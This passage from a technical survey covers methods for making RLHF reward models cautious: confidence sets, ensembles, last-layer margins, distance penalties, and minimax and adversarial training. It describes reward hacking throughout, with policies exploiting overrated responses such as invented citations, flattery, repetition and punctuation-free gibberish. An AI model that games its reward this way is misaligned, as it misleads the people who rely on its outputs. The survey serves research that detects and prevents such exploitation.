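Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) adapted lower confidence bounds to reward models in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which might come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood gives an estimate θ̂ of the weight vector θ.

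Instead of relying on this guess, their algorithm considers every θ in a confidence set:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ − θ̂) ≤ f²

Σ records how often and how strongly the compared answers differed in each feature or combination of features, so the set is narrower in directions where the comparisons tested the weights more often. The constant λ is small, and I is the identity matrix. The radius f shrinks roughly as √(d/n) with d features and n comparisons, though it grows exponentially with the size of the possible rewards. The set contains the true weights with high probability.

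The algorithm gives each policy the lowest value consistent with the set, and picks the policy for which this is highest:

pessimistic value = min over θ in the set of θ · (policy's average features − v)

The reference vector v is needed because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Suppose the only two answers to a prompt have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them measures the weight of the second feature but not that of the first, which they share. If v is zero, the margin for the answer (1, 1) grows without limit as λ approaches zero, even though the shared feature can't affect the choice. Setting v to (1, 0) cancels that feature and keeps the margin small. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

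They also construct a case where maximizing the best guess never becomes reliable. For example, suppose an invented citation has a true weight of −1 and a clear layout has a weight of 0.1.

| Answer | Invented citation | Clear layout | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between answers 1 and 2. The other is between answers 2 and 3, and in it the annotator has a 27% chance of preferring the invented citation. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives invented citations a positive weight, and the greedy policy picks answer 1 or 2, which is at least 1 worse than answer 4. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, which is above the 0.1 in Zhu and colleagues' theorem, and adding more comparisons between answers 1 and 2 would not reduce it.

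The pessimistic version gives answers 1 and 2 wide margins because the weight on invented citations is estimated from one comparison. This leaves answers 3 and 4, which differ only in layout, as do answers 1 and 2. The many comparisons between answers 1 and 2 therefore eventually show that answer 4 is better than answer 3. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss is at most a constant divided by √n.

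### When the assumptions fail

A margin based on sampling error protects only against sampling error. Suppose a reward model's features record whether an answer has citations but not whether they are real. In the data, 95% of the cited answers have real citations and a true reward of 1, while the rest have invented citations and a true reward of −1. With enough data, the lower bound for cited answers approaches their average of 0.9. A policy that learns to invent every citation still gets that score, though its true reward is −1. Its coverage looks perfect because the features can't distinguish its answers from those with real citations. Biased labels cause a similar failure. If annotators consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, more comparisons shrink the margin without correcting the reward estimate.

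The theory is weaker for nonlinear reward models, even when they can represent the true reward. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for these models has a term that does not shrink with more data. This may be a limitation of the proof, because they also show that the true weights minimize the training loss with unlimited data.

Margins can also be too small. Pessimistic value iteration needs all of them to hold at once. If each of 1,000 options has its own 95% margin, as many as 25 lower bounds may be too high on average, and picking the option with the highest bound favours those errors. Spreading the 5% risk over all 1,000 options fixes this and makes Hoeffding margins only 1.7 times as wide. Neural networks have no comparable formula, and calculating useful margins for neural reward models is a research problem of its own. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction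 for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute earlier practical failures of pessimism to poor uncertainty estimates. They use disagreement among several networks as the margin and keep the policy close to the data early in training, when that disagreement is least reliable.

If the data contain little good behaviour, valid margins still give a valid bound, but it can be too large to be useful. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) separates three sources of loss: the best actions may be missing from the supported set, the value estimates may be wrong, and pessimism itself adds loss. Even if the supported set includes the best actions, their value estimates may still be wrong. Pessimism would keep a language model from giving an excellent kind of answer that no annotator had judged, even with more labels for the usual kinds.

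Conservative Q-learning can penalise even behaviour with plenty of data, because its penalty depends on an action's share of the dataset, not on how many examples the action has. In the one-step formula with α = 0.1, a policy that always takes an action making up half the data loses 0.1 in score. If the action makes up only a tenth of the data, the policy loses 0.9, whether the dataset has a hundred examples or a million. Lowering α as data accumulate helps, but it also weakens the penalty on every other action.

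Zhang and colleagues mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots, keeping the total at a million samples. The performance of conservative Q-learning fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. Some of the decline may reflect lost information, because the expert data shrank from 500,000 samples to 100,000. But that reduction would widen a Hoeffding margin by a factor of only 2.2, while the method's one-step penalty for copying the expert would grow ninefold if random and expert actions never coincided.

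### What theory has relaxed since 2025

In tasks with many steps, annotators often judge only the complete sequence, and covering whole sequences is much harder than covering individual actions. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a policy always takes an action that appears in the data half the time, and that actions don't affect later states. Each action is twice as likely under the policy as in the data, but the whole sequence is 1,024 times as likely. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives guarantees that depend on the smaller, per-action ratio even when the feedback consists of preferences between whole sequences. However, if the objective is a nonlinear function of the whole sequence, learning from outcomes may require an impractical amount of data.

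Theorists have had less success relaxing the requirement that the model can represent the relevant value functions. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of offline reinforcement learning, reports that being able to represent just one policy's value function is not enough, even with several other favourable assumptions.

Other recent work studies policies trained with a KL penalty. Cutting the regret tenfold ordinarily takes about a hundred times as much data, but with a KL penalty it can take only about ten times as much. This is because the penalized objective is nearly flat around its optimum, so a small error in the rewards adds regret proportional to the square of the error. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for this faster rate. For some other penalties,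 including the chi-squared divergence, the faster rate requires neither pessimism nor a coverage condition.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, a policy that uses the plain reward estimates can match the rates that earlier work obtained with optimism or pessimism. In its experiments, the plain method performed about as well as more complicated ones. But these rates leave out constant factors, which can be enormous here. Under a KL penalty of weight 1/β and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no response more than e^β times as probable as the reference policy does, a limit of 2.7 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 20. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) explains that, without pessimism, the guarantees require either all-policy coverage or a factor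 that may grow exponentially with β. With lower confidence bounds, single-policy coverage is enough and the factor grows only polynomially. The paper also obtains the faster rate for the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's.

These results often assume that the reference policy also produced the training data, as *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) does for simplicity. In practice, the comparisons may come from other models, in which case staying close to the reference policy doesn't ensure coverage. The regret in these bounds also counts the KL penalty as part of the objective. At β = 1, plain estimates are fairly safe, but if the reference policy gives a response 1% of the time, the trained policy can give it at most 2.7% of the time, however good it is.

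## Estimating how uncertain a reward model is

A valid lower bound on every response's true reward would stop a policy from benefiting from overestimates, but an ordinary reward model gives a score with no margin of error. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that an annotator will prefer one response to the other, but it doesn't measure how confident the model should be in that prediction. The same score gap gives the same probability whether the training data contained thousands of similar pairs or none.

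Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the thing being measured. If half of all annotators like blunt answers and half dislike them, more labels won't make them agree. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as when the data contain no blunt answers. More labels would reduce it. A margin that protects against reward hacking has to reflect epistemic uncertainty.

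### Ensembles

The most direct method is to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and see how much their scores differ. The models should agree where the data determine a score, but they are likely to differ elsewhere because their scores there depend partly on chance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, review the early work. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), used ensembles of 3 to 10 members and introduced three rules for combining their scores:

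- **Mean:** average the scores.
- **Worst case:** take the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** take the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ tuned by hand.

They found that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but also found that ensemble members can share errors. The worst-case rule could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members were too alike.

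Later results do not favour one rule. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with each rule and had GPT-4 compare their responses with those of a common opponent. On requests for help, the worst-case rule did best with Llama 2, the mean did best with Mistral and Qwen2.5, and the three rules performed about equally well with Llama 3.

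An ensemble of K full models takes K times as much compute to train and run as a single model, and K times as much memory to store. Engineers can save memory by giving the members a common frozen network and training only a small add-on for each, but members that share most of their parameters may also share more errors.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one expression. They treat a response's reward r as a random variable with distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/K. Now imagine an adversary who can replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

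min over Q of { average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p) } = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

On the right, E is the average over p. The minimizing Q multiplies the probability of each score by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards low scores. As β grows very large, the penalty keeps Q close to p and the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

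Suppose eight of ten members score a response 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| β | Exact formula | Normal formula, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.60 |

At β = 2, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two dissenters from 20% to 53%. A response that all ten members scored 1.2 would still score 1.2 after this reweighting, so it would rank above the response they disagreed on, despite its lower mean.

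The normal formula's value is slightly too high at β = 2, because the formula doesn't account for the skew in the scores, and far too low at β = 0.1. Once β falls below a third, the value is lower than any member's score, which no reweighting of the ten scores could produce. The exact formula always gives a value between the lowest score and the mean.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate the shape of a distribution from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71%. The exact formula is also inaccurate with small samples, and its result is too high on average. If one in five reward models would give a response a low score, there is a 33% chance that an ensemble of five includes none of them, and both formulas then return the full score of 2.

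The value λ = 1/(2β) also depends on setting two β parameters equal, which Hahami and colleagues do for simplicity. One sets the strength of the policy's KL penalty and the other limits the adversary. This leaves engineers one less number to tune, but the derivation doesn't show that the two should match, and the paper doesn't test the rule in training.

A Bayesian treatment does not automatically produce caution either. The paper shows that one standard way of treating KL-penalized training as Bayesian inference gives the same formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)], which favours uncertain responses. At β = 2, the disputed response scores 1.66 under this formula, above the mean. If p were the correct posterior distribution, its mean would forecast the reward accurately, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse. The case for pessimism is that p may be wrong,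 especially on the unusual responses that optimization finds.

The labels are one source of error in p. Standard comparison data record a slight preference (51% to 49%) the same way as an overwhelming one (99% to 1%). Hahami and colleagues suggest recording the annotator's confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the annotator stated.

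### Margins from the last layer

A typical reward model converts each response into a list of d numbers, called an embedding, and then multiplies the embedding by a vector of weights to get the score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), treat the embedding as reliable and ask how accurately the data determine the weights. For a response with embedding e, their margin is

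b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + the sum of e eᵀ over all responses in the preference data

The constant b sets the confidence level. M records how often the training responses pointed in each direction of the embedding space. If the data contains 10,000 embeddings of length 1 in one direction and four in a direction at right angles to it, a new response has a margin of 0.01b in the first direction and 0.5b in the second. The margin shrinks as 1/√N, as it does with a simple count of N trials.

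A Bayesian last layer uses similar algebra. It starts with a normal prior over the final weights and calculates their posterior, which gives a normal distribution for each response's reward. The formula μ − σ²/(2β) then holds exactly, without the distortion in the ten-member example.

Both methods add little computation. Engineers calculate M⁻¹ once, and each response needs about d² extra multiplications. If d is 4,096, that is about 17 million, while a reward model with 7 billion parameters already uses billions of multiplications for every token it processes.

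The theorem behind Zhang and colleagues' margin assumes an infinitely wide network, and its error bound includes a constant that the margin omits. The constant is the same for every response, but the errors it covers can differ between responses, so the reduced score isn't a guaranteed lower bound. M also counts each response separately, so a feature shared by both answers in every pair appears well tested even though no comparison measured its weight. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's confidence set avoids this problem by using the differences between answers.

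Zhang and colleagues tested the margin in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. The margin generally rose as PPO widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Disagreement among three separate 7-billion-parameter models tracked the gap about as well. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly the size of the single proxy when combined, did much worse and was negatively correlated with the gap on a summarization task. Since the margin and the gap both tend to grow during training, a correlation over a whole run is only weak evidence that the margin can identify the overrated responses at any one moment.

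They also compared two ways of using the margin. The simpler one subtracts a penalty from each response's score separately. This can be too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst weights for each response, and no single set of weights may be that bad for all of them. The alternative, AdvPO, uses a single worst-case set of weights for the whole policy, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's algorithm does, and measures rewards relative to a set of reference responses. On the summarization task, judged by GPT-4 and human labellers, AdvPO won 67% of comparisons with the simpler penalty and lost 30%. It beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18%, but its lead shrank to 55% to 39% when PPO also used the reference responses, so those responses account for part of the gain.

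### Quantile reward models

A reward model can also learn to predict a distribution of ratings for each response. Dorka (2024) does this for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. For each attribute, linear functions of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model's features estimate 19 quantiles, from the 5% point of the distribution to the 95% point. To fit the 5% point, training penalizes an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the best fit leaves about 5% of the ratings below it. A small network then takes a weighted average of the attributes' quantiles, with weights that depend on the prompt.

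Each response still needs only one pass through the large network, and fitting the linear functions takes little compute because the features never change. But the method needs datasets with absolute ratings from annotators, since comparisons alone don't provide values to fit. Averaging the quantiles level by level also assumes that a response's worst ratings on one attribute coincide with its worst ratings on the others.

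To make a policy cautious, Dorka rewards it with the average of −exp(−λr) over the predicted distribution. This ranks responses in the same order as Hahami and colleagues' formula with β = 1/λ. For example, with λ = 2, if half of raters score a response 0 and half score it 1, it ranks equal to a response that every rater scores 0.28, although its mean score is 0.5.

In a training run, the cautious policy ended with higher 5% to 25% quantiles than a policy trained on the mean, and the two had similar average rewards. These measurements came from the same reward model that trained the policies, so they don't show whether people would have found fewer terrible answers from the cautious policy.

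Dorka states that the method models aleatoric uncertainty. The predicted spread can steer a policy away from answers that divide raters, but it doesn't measure how well the data support the reward model's prediction. A well-studied but controversial kind of answer gets a wide spread no matter how many ratings the data contain. An unfamiliar kind of answer can get a narrow spread around the wrong value, because the linear functions extrapolate. Using this spread in the pessimistic formula therefore guards against disagreement among raters but may leave the policy free to exploit gaps in the data.

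### Prediction error on the reward model's own features

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a method first used to encourage exploration. In the original method, an agent trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network. Predictions tend to be poor in unfamiliar situations, so the agent receives extra reward where the error is large. Yu and colleagues instead subtract the error from the reward, and call this caution.

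Their fixed target is the hidden state at the tenth layer of the reward model. They train a lightweight predictor to reproduce it on up to 5,000 responses that the policy wrote to training prompts, with no labels of any kind. During best-of-N, each response y to a prompt x gets the score

proxy score − λ × ‖predictor(x, y) − target(x, y)‖²

after they put both terms on the same scale. Computing the penalty costs about as much as scoring the response in the first place.

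In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 responses per problem, and a response counted as good only if its answer was correct. The predictor's training prompts all came from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard has other kinds of reasoning tasks. The accuracies with N = 512 responses per problem were as follows.

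| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The reward model alone had peaked at 79.3% on GSM8K at a smaller N before falling to 71.5%, so the combination prevented most of the decline and also beat that peak. When the predictor had to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's features, no weighting raised final GSM8K accuracy above 74.9%.

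The middle row shows that most of this gain didn't come from correcting the reward model's scores. Choosing the response with the most predictable features, without using the reward model, already gives 80.3% on GSM8K. Adding the reward model's score raises that result by 0.8 points but lowers the BigBench-Hard result by 11.1 points. A well-calibrated margin would have been large for the responses that the reward model overrated, which would have prevented much of that drop.

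Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the model to end with its answer in a fixed format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the response that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was wordy, wrong and lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted response rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but not all follow the format, and that the penalty filters out those that don't. A simple rule that discards badly formatted responses would be the natural control, but their baselines do not include one. Many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple choice, where guessing would do better than 1.7%, so unreadable answers probably explain much of the difference there as well.

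Prediction error also measures the reward model's uncertainty only indirectly. The predictor learns from the policy's responses, which Yu and colleagues use as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. The penalty therefore rises with how unusual a response is for the policy, whether or not annotators judged similar ones. The method depends on the predictor being imperfect, because one that matched the target everywhere would never give a penalty. In the tests, larger predictors fitted the features better but gave lower final accuracy (78% to 80%, against 81% to 82% for the lightweight ones).

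Yu and colleagues prove that caution works in a simplified setting where responses are normally distributed vectors. The true reward depends only on some directions, which the reward model scores correctly, but the model can be arbitrarily wrong about the rest. The predictor learns only from data in the correct directions, so its error measures how far a response extends into the others. If the misleading directions contribute as much variance to the proxy score as the correct ones, ordinary best-of-N gets only 71% of the achievable gain, however large N is. With the penalty, the share approaches 100% as N grows. The proof assumes that every error lies in a direction missing from the predictor's data, so it doesn't cover errors on familiar responses.

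### The information-bottleneck penalty

Miao and colleagues also penalize unusual responses, but first they train the reward model to discard irrelevant features. Their model compresses each response into a normal distribution over a short vector s and calculates the reward from a random draw of s. Training maximizes

log-likelihood of the annotators' choices − weight × KL(distribution of s, standard normal)

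with the KL term added up over both responses in a pair. This term is zero only if s carries no information about the response, so every feature that the model keeps has a cost. Features that don't help predict the annotators' choices should therefore disappear. This arrangement is called an information bottleneck.

In this compressed space, the responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking (for example, because they were repetitive or excessively cautious) lay far from the fine-tuned starting policy's responses. Miao and colleagues found this pattern with four language models and 15 datasets, though not in the feature space of an ordinary reward model. They turned it into a penalty proportional to the Mahalanobis distance

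D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's responses. The distance counts a deviation more heavily in a direction where those responses vary little. Miao and colleagues also track the share of responses that are improbably far away, and a sudden rise in this share can tell engineers to stop training.

They describe the penalty as equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the compressed space. To see why, suppose the reward is linear, w · (s − μ), and the weights w could lie anywhere in the ellipsoid (w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ γ² around their estimate ŵ. The lowest reward that any of these weights gives is ŵ · (s − μ) − γ D(s), which is the estimated reward minus the penalty.

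γ D(s) would be a true margin of error only if Σ described the reward model's training data. In these experiments, Σ describes the starting policy's responses. That policy was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the reward model was trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. The penalty therefore measures distance from the starting policy, and it can miss hacked responses that stay close to that policy's usual output. The bottleneck doesn't remove annotators' biases either, because it keeps features that help predict biased choices.

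The distance penalty made the most difference on prompts that test harmlessness. With Qwen2.5, the compressed reward model alone won 30% of GPT-4's comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 38%. Adding the distance penalty changed this to 34% wins and 27% losses. On ordinary requests for help, where hacking was rarer, the distance penalty usually had little effect. GPT-4 both identified hacked responses and judged the results, so anything it tends to miss affects both.

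### Errors that every member shares

Suppose a reward model's error on each response is the sum of two independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 1. All members of an ensemble share the first part, while the second is independent for each member. Averaging ten members reduces the standard deviation of the second part to 0.32 but leaves the first unchanged, so the total error has a standard deviation of 1.05. An estimate based on the members' disagreement would be only 0.32, because it misses the error they share. With 1,000 members, the estimate falls to 0.03, but the actual standard deviation is still 1.

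Best-of-N then selects for the shared errors. If 100 responses are equally good, a single member overestimates the winner by about 3.5 on average, and the mean of ten members overestimates it by about 2.6. Adding more members cannot bring this below 2.5. Subtracting the disagreement doesn't help, because the members in this example disagree by about the same amount on every response.

A disagreement penalty can push a policy towards errors that all ensemble members share. Suppose a policy could either invent citations, which eight of ten members score 2 and two score −1, or flatter the user, which all ten score 2. The true reward of both is −1. The mean rule gives them 1.4 and 2, so flattery leads by 0.6. The exact formula at β = 2 gives them 0.94 and 2, which widens the lead to 1.06. Even the worst-case rule leaves flattery at 2, because that is the lowest score any member gives it.

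Ensemble members can easily learn the same error, since they train on the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained model. Using different pretrained models can remove errors that come from the starting model, but not errors that come from the annotators, such as a preference for flattery. A Bayesian last layer is even more limited, because it amounts to an infinite ensemble whose members differ only in their final weights. They therefore share every error in the embedding, such as a failure to distinguish real citations from invented ones.

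## Training a reward model against a policy that exploits it

Ensembles and distance penalties apply a fixed formula to every response, whether or not a policy would ever produce it. Another approach is to use a policy to find overrated responses and then lower their scores. Suppose annotators have compared answers A and B many times, preferring A 80% of the time, and have never judged answer C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score 1.39 above B's, but C can have any score without affecting the fit. If C gets the highest score, a policy trained on this reward model will learn to give C.

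The minimax method chooses, from the reward models that fit the comparisons, the one that gives the optimizing policy the smallest advantage over a reference policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's algorithm does this with an explicit confidence set, but only for rewards that are linear in known features. More recent methods replace the set with a penalty for fitting the data badly, which works with any neural network.

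### PET

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their version PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimize

[policy's average score − reference policy's average score] + β × prediction loss on the comparisons

where the policy is always the one that does best under the current scores. The bracket lowers the scores of responses that this policy favours and raises those of the reference policy's responses, much as conservative Q-learning does with actions. Without the subtraction, the reward model could reduce the total by lowering every score equally, which would change nothing. The prediction loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and it keeps the reward model from giving low scores to answers that annotators clearly liked.

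In the example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often. At first the policy picks C, so training lowers C's score. This doesn't raise the prediction loss, because no comparison involves C. Once C scores below A, the policy switches to A, and training starts to shrink A's lead over B. That does raise the prediction loss, which limits how far the lead shrinks. With β = 10, the value Xu and colleagues used, and the loss averaged over comparisons, the lead settles at 1.10 instead of 1.39. Pessimism therefore distorts even well-tested scores a little, though A still ranks first here.

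Every change to the reward model changes which policy does best under it, and training a new policy by reinforcement learning each time would be slow and unstable. Xu and colleagues use best-of-N instead. Given any N responses, no other way of choosing among them can produce a higher score than taking the one with the highest score. Best-of-N with the current reward model is therefore the exact maximizer among all policies that select from N draws, and it needs no training. This turns a contest between two models into an ordinary minimization, with four operations per step:

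1. Take a batch of comparisons from the dataset.
2. For each prompt, draw 64 responses from a fine-tuned language model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Subtract the average score of the reference policy's responses from the average score of the selected ones, and add β times the prediction loss.
4. Change the reward model's weights to reduce this total.

The guarantee compares the resulting best-of-N policy with any other policy π that selects from N draws by some reward model in the class. If rewards lie between −R and R and the class contains the true reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ

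true reward of π − true reward of PET's policy ≤ K × (C² + 1) / √M

M is the number of comparisons, and C measures how well they cover π. To compute C, we divide each candidate reward model's error on the reward gap between π and the reference policy by its typical error on the gaps in the data, then take the largest ratio. As in pessimistic value iteration, only π needs good coverage.

The constant K is (1 + e^R)² × √(6 × log(S/δ)) / 4, where S is the number of reward models needed to approximate the whole class. With R = 3 and C = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until M reaches about 8,200 times log(S/δ). For a network with a billion parameters, that logarithm is very large. The theorem identifies which coverage matters, but it can't certify a real reward model. It also applies only to best-of-N, not to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

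### Results without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. All policies and reward models had 1 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the summaries. With best-of-64, replacing the ordinary reward model with the pessimistic one raised the win rate against the human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The gain was 9.8 points with best-of-16 but 2.6 with best-of-128.

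They then trained policies with PPO, with and without the usual KL penalty.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but the pessimistic one did not. Best-of-64 can move at most about 3.2 nats from its starting model, so the lower scores prevented a collapse even when the policy went far beyond the region PET had searched. The pessimistic model's 40.8% without the penalty was hardly better than the ordinary model's 40.2% with it, so PET replaced the KL penalty on this task without clearly improving on it. In direct comparisons with six other methods, PET's win rate ranged from 50.1% to 72.0%.

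In a second test, the policy had to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. The same classifier labelled the training comparisons and scored the results, so the true reward was known. PET with PPO reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the best alternative and 91.8% for PPO with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. Since the labels came from the true reward, this test doesn't show how well PET works with biased annotators.

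### A supervised loss as the adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, had earlier studied nearly the same contest, but with a KL penalty of weight τ on the policy. The penalty lets them solve for both players at once:

1. For a given reward r, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/τ) and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.
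2. Rearranging gives r = τ log(π/π_ref) + τ log Z. Each policy therefore implies a reward model, and training needs only the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on the same substitution.
3. The best policy's penalized score is τ log Z. Subtracting the score of a baseline response y cancels this term and leaves −τ log π(y), plus a constant.

The last expression is the standard supervised loss for imitating y. With the annotators' preferred responses as y, the contest reduces to minimizing the DPO loss plus a small multiple of this imitation loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues call the method RPO. The derivation has to swap the order of the minimum and the maximum, which is valid for linear reward models but not in general for neural networks.

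In their example, the data contain one comparison, in which A beat B, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time minimizes it just as well as one that always gives A. Adding the imitation loss breaks the tie in favour of always giving A.

The measured benefit is small. In tests on two models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points. In Xu and colleagues' tests, RPO did worse than DPO on both tasks, with a win rate of 34.0% on TL;DR compared with DPO's 38.8%.

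### Pessimism about preferences

A preference model takes two responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. Unlike a set of scores, it can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Because there is no score to maximize, the policy is trained to win at least half of its comparisons with any opponent policy. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) adds an adversary that chooses the least favourable preference model among those that fit the data.

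Gupta and colleagues show that pessimism can backfire when the opponent may give any response. Suppose A always beats B and nobody has compared C with anything. The opponent can give C, and the adversary can choose a preference model in which C beats A. In the worst case, a policy that always gives A then wins nothing, while one that gives A and C equally often wins a quarter of the time. Pessimism thus pushes the policy towards C, the one response with no comparison data. Allowing only opponents that the data cover fixes this and makes always giving A the best choice. Gupta and colleagues prove that the resulting policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any covered policy, minus an error that shrinks as the plausible preference models come to agree on the data.

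The practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy against a moving average of its own past versions while training the preference model to lower the policy's win rate. A penalty discourages the preference model from departing from its original predictions on the data. PRPO does the same with a reward model. P3O can also restrict the opponent by mixing in the distribution of responses in the data, but the language-model experiments set that distribution's share to zero because the reference policy was already similar to it. The experiments therefore test the pessimism without this restriction.

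With a 770-million-parameter policy on TL;DR, P3O won 63% to 66% of comparisons against three methods that lack pessimism and 53% against PRPO, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Flash. With an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, P3O won 69% against DPO but only 33% against Nash-EMA, which also trains against its own past versions but has no pessimism. Nash-EMA's answers were about 40% to 50% longer, and more than half of them were lists. When the judge had to value conciseness as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO came out ahead. The ranking therefore depends on whether the judge favors long answers, as the reward model does.

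### Searching for overrated responses

Minimax training lowers scores without checking whether the responses are bad. The empirical alternative is to collect overrated responses, label them and retrain. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their method Adv-RM. It trains an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning to maximize

target model's score − λ × second reward model's score

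with λ around 10, provided that the target model scores the response above the starting policy's average. Responses on which the two models disagree by an unusually large amount become training examples. No annotator labels them. Adv-RM simply pairs each one with an above-average response from the starting policy and marks the adversarial response as worse. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain from scratch and repeat. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

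An 8-billion-parameter adversary successfully attacked much larger reward models. Human annotators confirmed 100% of the attacks they checked on a 27-billion-parameter model, which gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. They confirmed 83% on a 70-billion-parameter model, which gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and 79% on a 340-billion-parameter model, which gave high scores to text without punctuation.

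With real preference data, policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. In a separate test with a gold reward model, the best true reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit is more warning before the decline. The reward model's score on RewardBench barely moved, from 83.3 to 84.0, which is further evidence that such benchmarks don't detect the errors that policies learn to exploit. Two rounds tripled the compute needed for the whole pipeline.

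Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between disagreement and quality, which was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among adversarial ones. Disagreement is therefore good for finding extreme failures but adds mostly noise as an everyday penalty. Like an ensemble penalty, it also misses errors that both models share. For example, with λ = 10, the adversary's reward for a flattering response that both models score 2 is −18, so training steers the adversary away from flattery.

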